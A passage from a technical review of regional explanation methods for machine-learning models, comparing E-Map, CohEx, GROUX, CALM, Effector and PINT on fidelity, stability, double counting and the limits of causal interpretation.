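1. Compute a local linear explanation at each corner of the box. To do this, find the nearest point at which the model's decision changes, and fit a plane to the decision boundary there.
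2. If the explanations at the corners differ by more than a tolerance ε, cut the box in half across the feature whose opposite faces disagree most. Repeat both steps in each half.
3. Merge boxes whose explanations agree within the tolerance.
4. Average the explanations in each merged region, weighting each box by its volume.

The analyst sets ε, which determines the number of regions. E-Map produced four regions for a boosted-tree model of heart disease, using age, cholesterol and an electrocardiogram reading as features. In one region, covering ages 29 to 44 and cholesterol from 285 to 364, cholesterol had a weight of 0.68 and age had a weight of 0.26. In another, which took three separate boxes to describe, the three features had nearly equal weights.

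The boxes are readable and leave no gaps within the chosen ranges. However, they include combinations of feature values that no patient has, and weighting by volume gives those combinations as much influence as regions with many patients. Checking only the corners is risky, since a box whose corners agree can still contain an exception in the middle. The number of corners also doubles with each added feature, from 256 for eight features to over a million for 20.

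To measure fidelity, Chowdhury and colleagues drew 500 points uniformly from the box and counted how often the explanation gave the same label as the model. With four regions, E-Map agreed with the model on 86% of the points for heart disease and 88% for diabetes, averaged over four types of model. Methods that show four representative instances with their explanations agreed on 49% to 62%. This is a weak baseline, because a coin toss would agree about half of the time.

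E-Map's descriptions are also longer, at roughly 60 numbers against 12. Its fidelity depends heavily on the model. With the same tolerance for every model, fidelity was 97% for a logistic regression on the heart data but only 56% for a support vector machine, whose decision boundary is more curved.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared E-Map with MUSE in a study with ten students. MUSE is an older method that learns two sets of rules together, one to define regions and the other to describe predictions inside them. The students predicted labels slightly better with MUSE. They were 46% more accurate with E-Map at identifying which features mattered in a region, but the study took the correct answers from LIME, whose explanations E-Map is designed to approximate. Only three of the ten students found E-Map easier to understand.

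### CohEx: recomputing explanations as the groups change

Meng and colleagues argue directly that one can't choose the groups first and explain them afterwards. Their method, CohEx, converts local explanations such as SHAP or LIME into group explanations. The explanation of a group, or cohort, is the average of its members' importance scores, so strictly speaking CohEx doesn't fit a surrogate. But it faces the same joint problem, because it computes each score using only data from the instance's own cohort. Moving a border changes the scores, which may then call for a different border. CohEx minimises

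(1/n) Σ ‖scores of x − average scores of its cohort‖² + λ · √((k − k*)/n)

where n is the number of instances and k the number of cohorts. The second term applies only when k exceeds k*, the number the analyst expected.

CohEx picks random instances as centres, assigns every instance to the nearest centre and computes the scores within each cohort. It then adds or removes centres to make the scores in each cohort more alike, recomputes the scores and repeats until the objective stops improving. CohEx then restarts the search from new random centres and keeps the best result. Because each instance belongs to its nearest centre, the cohorts cover every instance without overlapping, but they are not defined by rules. Meng and colleagues describe each cohort afterwards by its most uniform and most unusual features, and suggest rule-based borders as future work.

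Methods that recompute the scores can find groups that methods using fixed scores miss. In a simulated medical example, a small tree classified patients by age and family history of a disease. LIME gave age the higher score for almost everyone, so methods that started from those scores found no group in which family history mattered more. CohEx, which recomputes the scores, found such a group, for which the relevant part of the model's decision boundary was horizontal.

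Meng and colleagues also randomly altered the model's predictions outside a cohort to test how much the cohort's explanation changed. On the bike data, the explanations changed by 0.50 with CohEx and by at least 2.5 with VINE, REPID and a version of CohEx that computed the scores only once.

CohEx also had the lowest cost on the bike data, 0.32, compared with 0.48 when it computed the scores only once. Some of that difference may be artificial, because smaller regions tend to shrink the scores, as Laberge and colleagues found with FD-Trees. In the medical example, a version of REPID with reweighted scores had a slightly lower cost than CohEx.

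CohEx's main weakness is that repeated runs on the same data give different cohorts. Meng and colleagues measured the agreement between runs on a scale where 100% means identical groupings and random groupings score about zero. CohEx scored 44% on the bike data, while REPID, which involves no random choices, scored 100%. An analyst who runs CohEx once and interprets its four cohorts could easily reach a different interpretation after a second run.

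### GROUX: a separate predictor for each cluster

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, also fit a simple model to each group, but they train it on the true labels. Their method, GROUX, involves no black box, so its models are predictors rather than surrogates, and there is no fidelity to measure. Like Ma, they call the result "meso-level".

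GROUX first approximates each feature by short line segments and replaces each value with the slope and intercept of its segment. It then clusters the instances so that each cluster has a similar mix of classes, since a regression fitted to a cluster with only one class would have nothing to learn. Finally, it fits a logistic regression to each cluster. A new instance goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, so every instance is covered, but again no rules describe the clusters.

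In an example with census incomes, GROUX found three groups with average ages of about 36, 39 and 45. Education had an importance of 0.47 in the youngest group, 0.16 in the middle one and 0.02 in the oldest. Setzu and colleagues suggest that education matters most before people have built up experience. But the groups also differ greatly in capital gains, and the averages don't show where one group ends and the next begins.

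Within their own groups, the models had an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 84%, compared with 70% for k-means clusters. When GROUX assigned the instances itself, the best settings for each dataset gave 73%, compared with 72% for a decision tree and 67% for a single logistic regression. Accuracy probably dropped from 84% because the groups are fixed first. GROUX uses the labels to form its clusters, and a new instance has no label to show where it belongs.

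The results also depend on tuning. GROUX averaged 63% across all settings, below the single logistic regression. The line-segment encoding, which is meant to produce groups that suit linear models, barely changed accuracy but reduced the average number of groups from 24 to 20.

### A network that small trees can imitate

One can train the model so that surrogates will fit it, rather than search for surrogates that fit a finished model. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) does this for regions that experts define in advance. In intensive care, for example, doctors already reason differently about patients at different levels of risk.

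During training, the method fits a decision tree to the network's predictions in each region and measures the tree's average path length, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach a prediction. It then penalises long paths by adding a term to the network's prediction error.

Penalising the sum of all regions' path lengths worked poorly. If two regions have path lengths of 2 and 8, the network can lower the sum from 10 to 8 by predicting the same outcome for everyone in the simpler region, without simplifying the complicated one. Wu and colleagues therefore penalised only the region with the longest paths. This produced balanced trees, but two regions tended to alternate as the most complex, and training took nine times as long. Their final version penalises the few most complex regions together, which gives nearly the same result at normal speed.

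Path length changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small extra network for each region to estimate the path length from the main network's weights.

They tested the penalties on artificial data with five regions:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all the data | 84.5% | 6.3 |
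| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex region | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| A few most complex regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalties improved accuracy by preventing overfitting, since the training labels were noisy and the true borders were simple. The regions also matched how the data was built, which helped.

On six real datasets, the trees agreed with the network on 88% to 91% of instances. Wu and colleagues don't aim for 100%, because the network would then be no more accurate than the trees. But a doctor following the trees would reach a different answer from the network on about one prediction in ten.

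The trees have readable rules, and so do the regions if experts define them, but the regions need not cover every instance. For four of the datasets, Wu and colleagues used k-means clusters instead of expert-defined regions, although they think regions must correspond to categories people understand.

An intensive care specialist confirmed that mental status was a key factor in the tree for ventilation, and proposed new regions based on whether patients were already on a ventilator. An HIV specialist preferred a tree taken from the network to one trained directly on the same region, because the former used more genetic information about the virus. Comments from two specialists are limited evidence that the trees are usable.

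### CALM: several curves per feature

Conditionally additive local models (CALMs) remove the need for imitation. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* defines the prediction as

constant + Σ (curve of feature j in the region that applies to it)

A feature may have several curves, unlike in an additive model, and the values of the other features determine which one applies. On the bike data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off, temperature has separate curves for day and night, and humidity has a single curve. For classification, the sum gives the log-odds.

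Training has four steps:

1. **Train a reference model.** This is a black box, by default the boosted trees of XGBoost, and it serves only to reveal interactions.
2. **Propose regions.** For each feature whose heterogeneity is at or above the median, grow a tree on the other features, as REPID does. By default the tree has at most two levels, and each split must reduce the heterogeneity by at least 5%.
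3. **Discard redundant trees.** Add trees one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves an additive imitation of the reference model. Stop when the next tree would explain less than one additional percent of the variance.
4. **Fit the curves to the true outcomes.** Improve one curve at a time, using only the instances in its region, while taking account of what all the other curves already predict.

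The third step matters because an interaction raises the heterogeneity of both features involved. In the original artificial example, giving x1 two curves, one for each sign of x3, raises the share of variance that the imitation explains from 10% to 100%. A tree for x3 would then add nothing, so CALM drops it.

Separate trees also keep the model small. For the ten independent pairs of interacting features, GADGET would need 1,024 shared regions, while CALM needs ten extra curves. CALM can also express some interactions that a model with pairwise terms can't. On simulated data where the curve of x3 depended on the signs of both x1 and x2, CALM explained 99% of the variance and a pairwise model explained 71%. When the data had a smooth interaction between two features, CALM explained slightly less than the pairwise model, 96% against 97%.

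A plot with one curve per region can hide part of a feature's effect, because changing that feature can also switch the region of another. On the bike data, moving from 6am to 7am changes which temperature curve applies, and this adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the curve for the hour doesn't show. CALM marks such places with dotted lines.

The height of a curve is also partly arbitrary. CALM gives 8am on a working day a contribution of +246 rentals, but lowering the whole working-day curve by 50 and raising the contribution of the working-day feature by 50 would leave every prediction the same. The appendix to the CALM paper acknowledges this. The shift doesn't affect changes along the curve, such as the fall of 353 rentals between 8am and 10am.

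### How accurate CALM is

The evaluation used 24 public datasets and the same settings throughout. The additive model was EBM, which builds its curves from boosted trees, and the pairwise model was EBM with added two-feature terms. A result counts as better or worse only if the difference exceeds the variation between the five test folds.

| CALM compared with | Regression (14 datasets) | Classification (10 datasets) |
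|---|---|---|
| EBM (additive) | 8 better, 6 level | 3 better, 7 level |
| EBM with pairwise terms | 1 better, 5 level, 8 worse | 7 level, 3 worse |
| XGBoost (black box) | 3 better or level, 11 worse | 6 better or level, 4 worse |

CALM never did worse than the additive model. The paper's abstract calls CALM's accuracy "broadly comparable" to that of pairwise models, which fits the classification results but somewhat overstates the regression results. Where XGBoost outperformed the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. A third level of splits raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow.

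By default, CALM added about eight curves to the additive model, while the pairwise model added 14 or 15 two-dimensional surfaces. When the researchers refitted CALM on different parts of the data, 71% of the features had the same tree in all five fits. That figure includes features that CALM never split, whose trees are trivially the same.

In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the pairwise model's curve and heatmaps. The researchers didn't vary the order of the two formats, so practice may have affected the difference.

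### Replacing the black box or explaining it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of explained black boxes. Methods like CALM strengthen this argument because they reduce the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model. A surrogate can always misdescribe the model for the person concerned, and for some models in the studies above it would often have done so. CALM avoids this problem because its curves produce the prediction.

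The case is quite strong for tabular classification. XGBoost was better than the plain additive model on only five of the ten datasets, so using the additive model on the other five lost no accuracy. In regression the black box usually predicted better, and whether the loss matters depends on its size and on how serious an error would be. An analyst can measure the loss by training both models on their own data. Training CALM took less than a minute on 19 of the 24 datasets.

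Replacing the model isn't always possible, however. A defendant's lawyer can't substitute a CALM for COMPAS, and an auditor who trained a new model would learn little about the one in use. CALM also needs meaningful columns, whereas GIME can use the words in film reviews to explain how a language model treats them. If a feature in a CALM interacts with many others, its plot fills with curves and dotted lines and becomes hard to read. A reader may then be better off with a rougher surrogate of known fidelity.

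## Checking that regions are real and explanations faithful

Measuring a surrogate's fidelity is simple because a surrogate makes predictions. For a set of curves, someone first has to decide how a reader would turn them into a prediction. Fidelity is also not enough, because a region can describe the model accurately and still reflect noise in the training data or disappear after retraining.

### Predicting from the curves alone

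Britton proposes a test called the Information Ceiling. It simulates a reader who has only the plots and tries to reproduce the model's predictions. For each instance, the simulated reader does the following:

1. For every feature, pick the curve that applies to the instance.
2. Read the height of that curve at the instance's own value, as a difference from the average prediction.
3. Add the heights for all features to the average prediction.

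The score is r², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the simulated reader reproduces. With PD, the reader has one curve per feature. With VINE, the reader uses the curve whose rule the instance satisfies, and with ICE, the instance's own curve.

VINE's curves scored higher than PD on all three of Britton's datasets (bike rentals, Boston house prices and diabetes) and higher than ICE on two. ICE itself was scarcely better than PD on two datasets. ICE's results are odd, since an instance's own curve ought to be the best guide to its prediction. Britton suspects that extrapolation makes single ICE curves unstable and that VINE averages out the instabilities.

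There is a simpler explanation, which is that adding up the curves counts interactions more than once. In the artificial case, the prediction is 3·x1 + x3 if x3 is above 0 and −3·x1 + x3 otherwise. The PD reader gets nothing from the flat curve of x1 and x3 from the other curve, so the interaction is missing. The ICE reader gets ±3·x1 from the centred curve of x1. But the centred curve of x3 also contains the interaction, and its height is ±3·x1 + x3. The total is ±6·x1 + x3, which overshoots by exactly as much as PD undershoots. (This assumes that each ICE curve is centred on its own average. Britton says only that the plots are mean-centred.)

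VINE has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it gives x1 two curves, split by the sign of x3, and gives x3 two curves, split by the sign of x1. The table shows how much of the variance the simulated reader then reproduces.

| Features with separate curves | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| None (PD) | 10% |
| x1 only | 100% |
| x3 only | 77.5% |
| x1 and x3 (VINE) | 32.5% |
| Every instance has its own curves (ICE) | 10% |

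VINE performs best, and ICE and PD perform equally well, as Britton found on two datasets. Because the exact rule involves no unstable extrapolation, double counting alone can produce this pattern.

"Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the score is a limit only for readers who add up all the curves. A reader who noticed that both pairs of curves describe the same interaction, and used only the pair for x1, would reproduce every prediction.

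The table also shows that lowering heterogeneity does not always make an explanation more faithful. Dividing the curves of x3 at x1 = 0 lowers their heterogeneity from 3 to ¾, because the instances on each side respond more alike. But if x1 already has separate curves, the same division lowers the share of variance that the explanation reproduces from 100% to 32.5%.

Britton suggests extending the test to local explanations by choosing a few representative instances, fitting a LIME model to each, and predicting every other instance with the model of the nearest representative. The score would then depend on the number of representatives and the distance measure, and Britton does not specify either.

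### Effector's account of the bike data

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that guards against double counting. The package's 2026 version first looks for regions separately for each feature, as REPID does. It then accepts the candidate split that adds most to the explained variance, which is the same kind of score as Britton's. It measures how much each remaining candidate would add beyond the splits already accepted, and rejects any that would add less than one percentage point. CALM discards redundant trees in much the same way.

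The example is a neural network trained on the hourly bike records. One PD curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Effector also scores each feature's importance (the spread of its average curve) and heterogeneity, both in units of rentals. The hour scores by far the highest on both, with an importance of 122 and a heterogeneity of 96.

Effector first splits the hour curve by working day. It then splits days off by temperature, since leisure rides depend on warm weather, and working days by year, since the service grew between 2011 and 2012. These splits reduce the hour's heterogeneity from 96 to 55. The next table shows the result for each candidate, with gains in percentage points of explained variance.

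| Feature whose curve is divided | Gain on its own | Gain after the accepted splits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | +18.7 | (accepted first) | accepted |
| Temperature | +2.4 | +1.1 | accepted |
| Working day | +5.5 | −4.5 | rejected as redundant |
| Year | +2.6 | −0.6 | rejected as redundant |
| Humidity | +1.6 | +0.3 | rejected, gain too small |
| Wind speed | +0.1 | 0.0 | rejected, gain too small |

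The hour already has separate curves for working days and days off, so giving the working-day feature separate effects at different hours would describe the same interaction twice. Rejecting that split therefore doesn't mean that working days are unimportant. Gkolemis and colleagues write that the two redundant splits add nothing once the hour has been divided, but their figures are negative, so these splits would make the explanation worse. The same happens in the artificial case, where dividing the curve of x3 adds 67.5 points on its own but removes 67.5 points if the curve of x1 is already divided.

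The accepted splits raise the explained variance to 90.2%. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the actual rentals, which have a standard deviation of 181, the explanation typically differs from the network's output by about 57 rentals, down from about 99 with the global curves. This is close to the network's own error on test data, which is about 54 rentals.

A figure like this is still unusual. Gkolemis and colleagues compared nine other libraries in July 2026, and none reported how much of the model's variance its explanation reproduces.

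### What a high score can hide

Explained variance gives little weight to rare exceptions, so Gkolemis and colleagues go too far in saying that someone who studies these curves "understands 90.2% of the model's behavior".

Suppose the slope of x1 is +3 for the 2% of instances with the highest x3 and −3 for all others, and the prediction also includes x3 itself. An explanation with one curve per feature reproduces 93% of the variance overall, but its curve for x1 slopes the wrong way for all of those 2%. The squared error on them is nearly four times the variance of their predictions, so guessing their average prediction would be more accurate than using the curve.

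Calculating the score separately for each known group would reveal the problem if someone had thought of the right group. Otherwise, one could run a subgroup search with the squared difference between the explanation and the model as the target. The top-ranked subgroups would be those for which the explanation is least reliable.

### Testing for interactions with shuffled outcomes

A faithful explanation of a model also describes any noise that the model has learned. Relative scores make this worse, because they can be large even when there is almost nothing to explain. In one of the REPID simulations, x10 had no influence on the outcome, but REPID's scores indicated strong interactions with it in some repetitions. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the curves of x10 hardly varied, so a split could remove a large share of that negligible variation. They propose also requiring a minimum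 absolute reduction.

PINT, the screening procedure used with GADGET, provides a threshold for how much heterogeneity is more than noise. For each feature, it compares the heterogeneity in the real model with what the same kind of model produces when there is nothing to learn:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the instances and leave the features as they are.
2. Train the model again on the shuffled data and calculate the heterogeneity of every feature.
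3. Repeat this 100 or 200 times.
4. Select a feature if its heterogeneity in the real model exceeds about 95% of the shuffled values.

With 100 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the real value must exceed the 96th smallest of the shuffled ones. Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes instead of the feature under test so that each retrained model can be used to test every feature. They also do it to preserve the correlations between features, so that any heterogeneity arising from noise and correlation together appears in the shuffled models too.

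A simulation to measure PINT's error rates used 500 instances of four independent features. The outcome was β·x1·x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β ranged from 0 to 3. The model was a support vector machine, and each setting was repeated 1,000 times. With β = 0, PINT selected each feature in about 5% of the runs, as it should. As β increased, it selected x1 and x2 almost every time, and the false alarms for x3 and x4 fell towards zero.

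False alarms became rarer because a model relies less on useless features when the data contain a real signal. A model trained on shuffled data has only noise to fit, and may then use x3 and x4 more than the real model does. PINT is therefore conservative, and a feature that it doesn't select may still interact with others. For the random forest trained on the bike data, every feature except the hour and the working day had a p-value close to 1. The effects of those features were less heterogeneous in the real forest than in almost all the forests trained on shuffled data, but the features may still have interactions. Effector did find a small gain from dividing the temperature curve, though with a different model and a different measure of the effect.

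PINT also improves the regions. In another simulation, x3 was nearly a copy of x2, x4 was irrelevant, and the outcome was x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2. Without screening, GADGET also split on x3, and sometimes on x4. PINT correctly excluded both features in all 30 repetitions. With 300 instances and PD, screening reduced the median number of regions from four to three, and GADGET still removed 92% of the heterogeneity of x1, compared with 94% without screening. With 500 instances, the median stayed at four. With ALE, however, screening occasionally also excluded x1 or x2, wrongly.

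### When PINT fails

Herbinger and colleagues describe PINT as a procedure and not a formal statistical test. Shuffling removes all effects, including main effects, whereas a feature without interactions can still have a main effect. They prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most α + ε, where α is the significance level and

ε = max over t of [P(H > t in the real model) − P(H > t in a shuffled model)]

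Here H is the heterogeneity of a feature that has no interactions in the true relationship. If H is never more likely to exceed any threshold t in the real model than in a shuffled one, ε is zero and the 5% guarantee holds.

In their counterexample, x3 equals exp(x2) plus a little noise, and the outcome equals β·x1·exp(x2) plus noise. The outcome depends only on x1 and x2, but x1·x3 is a simpler formula that gives nearly the same values, so the support vector machine tends to learn x1·x3 instead. PINT then selects x3 in more than 5% of the runs.

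Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. The model does use an interaction between x1 and x3, so a regional explanation that splits on x3 describes the model correctly, but it is wrong as a description of how the data arose.

### Checking regions on fresh instances

PINT selects features, not regions. Even if x1 clearly interacts with another feature, the third split in its tree may look useful only by chance, as an exceptional subgroup can.

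Suppose 100 instances have slopes of +3 or −3 that are unrelated to any other feature. Dividing them at random into two groups removes about 1% of the heterogeneity on average. A search that tries up to 99 thresholds on each of ten features and keeps the best split can remove several times as much, but that split would remove nothing on new instances. Measuring heterogeneity on held-out data shows this, and the same precaution applies to explained variance.

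Britton used the same instances to train the models, form the clusters and score the curves, arguing that the model was of more interest than the data. That is a fair reason not to worry about the model's accuracy, but VINE's clusters and rules were also fitted to those instances. Britton expects similar results on unseen data but did not test this. The difference is probably small for the 17,379 bike records, but it could be larger for the diabetes data, which has only 442 instances.

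Fresh instances for this check don't need known outcomes, because the comparison is with the model's predictions. For example, a bank could check its regions on applications that are still open. Checking whether the model itself is right does require the outcomes.

### Whether the same regions appear again

Trees choose one split at a time and never revise it. If two candidate splits are nearly tied, a few instances can decide between them, and the choice changes every split further down. The perfect agreement between REPID's runs in the CohEx comparison doesn't rule out this instability, because every run used the same data.

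Herbinger and colleagues tested the more relevant kind of stability on the most complicated simulation in the REPID paper, which had ten features, five of which interacted with x2. In each of 30 repetitions, they drew 2,000 new instances, trained four models and recorded the first three levels of REPID's tree for x2.

The first split was on x4 in every repetition and for all four models, with a threshold very close to the true value of 0. The most common split was on x8 at the second level and on x3 at the third. The trees barely differed between repetitions for the additive model, which Herbinger and colleagues had given the correct interactions, but varied more for the random forest and the support vector machine. They point out that these two models may have learned different interactions each time, in which case different trees would be correct. They conclude that the upper levels are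 robust as long as the models have learned the same interactions.

That condition matters because an analyst normally has only one dataset and one model. The first split was also easier to find in this experiment because the interaction with x4 was a clean step at 0. Even a simple split becomes less certain when features are strongly correlated. In the GADGET simulation that varied the correlation between x1 and x3, the range of thresholds found with PD across 30 neural networks rose from 0.09 without correlation to 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9. With ALE, the range stayed at 0.10.

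On real data, CALM's trees also changed for some features between refits, but different trees don't always give different explanations. In the case where the slope of x1 is +3 if x2 and x3 are both above 0 and −3 otherwise, a few instances may determine whether REPID splits on x2 or x3 first. Depending on that split, an instance with x2 above 0 and x3 below 0 belongs to a region with either a quarter or half of the data, but its curve has a slope of −3 in both trees. A measure of stability should therefore compare the curves that the same instances receive, as well as the rules.

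This takes little compute when the model stays fixed. In Effector, calculating the PD effects for 10,000 instances and five features took 0.27 seconds, and the search for regions then took about a millisecond because it reused those effects. Repeating the search on 100 random samples of the rows would therefore take about a tenth of a second. Retraining the model each time takes longer, but it also covers the variation that Herbinger and colleagues thought most likely to change the trees.

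### From the model to the world

A region can pass all of these checks and still reveal less than it seems to. "The slope of x1 reverses when x3 is above 0" can be a claim about three different things:

- **The model.** Its predictions respond to x1 differently in the two regions.
- **The data.** Average outcomes follow x1 differently in the two regions.
- **Causes.** Changing x1 would have different consequences in the two regions.

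All the methods that explain a trained model provide evidence for the first claim. The PINT counterexample shows why the second doesn't follow, because its model uses an interaction with a feature that the true rule doesn't contain.

Another reason is that models with similar accuracy can learn different effects, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GADGET can give different results for different models, and suggest that comparing them may be informative. Britton found a contrast between working days and days off with boosted trees, and the same contrast appeared when Herbinger and colleagues used a random forest and Gkolemis and colleagues used a neural network. One can also confirm it without a model by averaging the recorded rentals for each hour on the two kinds of day.

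Predictive accuracy is a more general check. If an additive model predicts new outcomes as well as a model with interactions, there is little reason to think the interactions are real. In the evaluation of CALM, regional curves predicted no better than an additive model on seven of ten classification datasets. A regional explanation of a black box trained on one of those seven datasets might be faithful to the model, but it would be weak evidence about the people or things in the data.

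Causal claims need more than an accurate model. Britton recalls a model of pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and treated patients with asthma aggressively, which improved their outcomes. A regional explanation for "patients with asthma" could describe both the model and the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to justify giving these patients less urgent care would endanger them.

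Confounding can also differ between regions and create a contrast between their explanations that has no causal basis. Suppose that in two hospitals a patient's risk is 2·severity − dose, so that each extra unit of a drug lowers the risk by 1. In hospital A, doctors give every patient a dose equal to the severity. In hospital B, the dose is unrelated to severity. If nobody recorded severity, an accurate model will predict a risk of +dose in hospital A and −dose in hospital B, apart from a constant.

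GADGET would split these data by hospital and remove all the heterogeneity. The regions would be stable, hold on new patients and appear with any accurate model. But the conclusion that the drug harms patients in hospital A would be false, because the drug works equally well in both hospitals. Researchers could discover this by recording severity or assigning the doses at random, but not by analysing the trained model further.

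### Whether people benefit

There is much less evidence that regional explanations help people than there is on their fidelity. Britton complains that most evaluations of visual explanations rely on examples chosen by the developers or on participants' comments. VINE itself had no user study, and Britton leaves its usefulness to data scientists for future work. Researchers have mainly evaluated REPID, GADGET and Effector on heterogeneity, explained variance, recovery of known interactions and running time.

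Participants in the GIME and E-Map studies compared one regional method with another, and those in the CALM study compared two kinds of interpretable model. Pastor and colleagues came closest to testing regional explanations against local ones when they compared DivExplorer with LIME, but participants had to name subgroups with many errors, which DivExplorer lists directly and LIME does not.

None of these studies compared a group of people shown a model's global curves with a group shown its regional curves. A researcher could ask both groups to predict the model's output for new instances and to say how the output would change if one feature changed.

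Britton suggests comparing people's accuracy in such tasks with the Information Ceiling. If the curves can reproduce 90% of the variance but people reproduce only 50%, the problem is the plot or how people read it. Britton cites research in which people exaggerated some features of line charts and overlooked others.

Regional curves also add a step at which people can go wrong. To use Effector's regions for the hour, a reader has to check whether it is a working day, then the year or the temperature, and then read one of four curves. Someone who picks the wrong curve may predict worse than someone who has only the average curve. A study would need to record how often people choose the right region and how long it takes them, as well as how accurate their final answers are.
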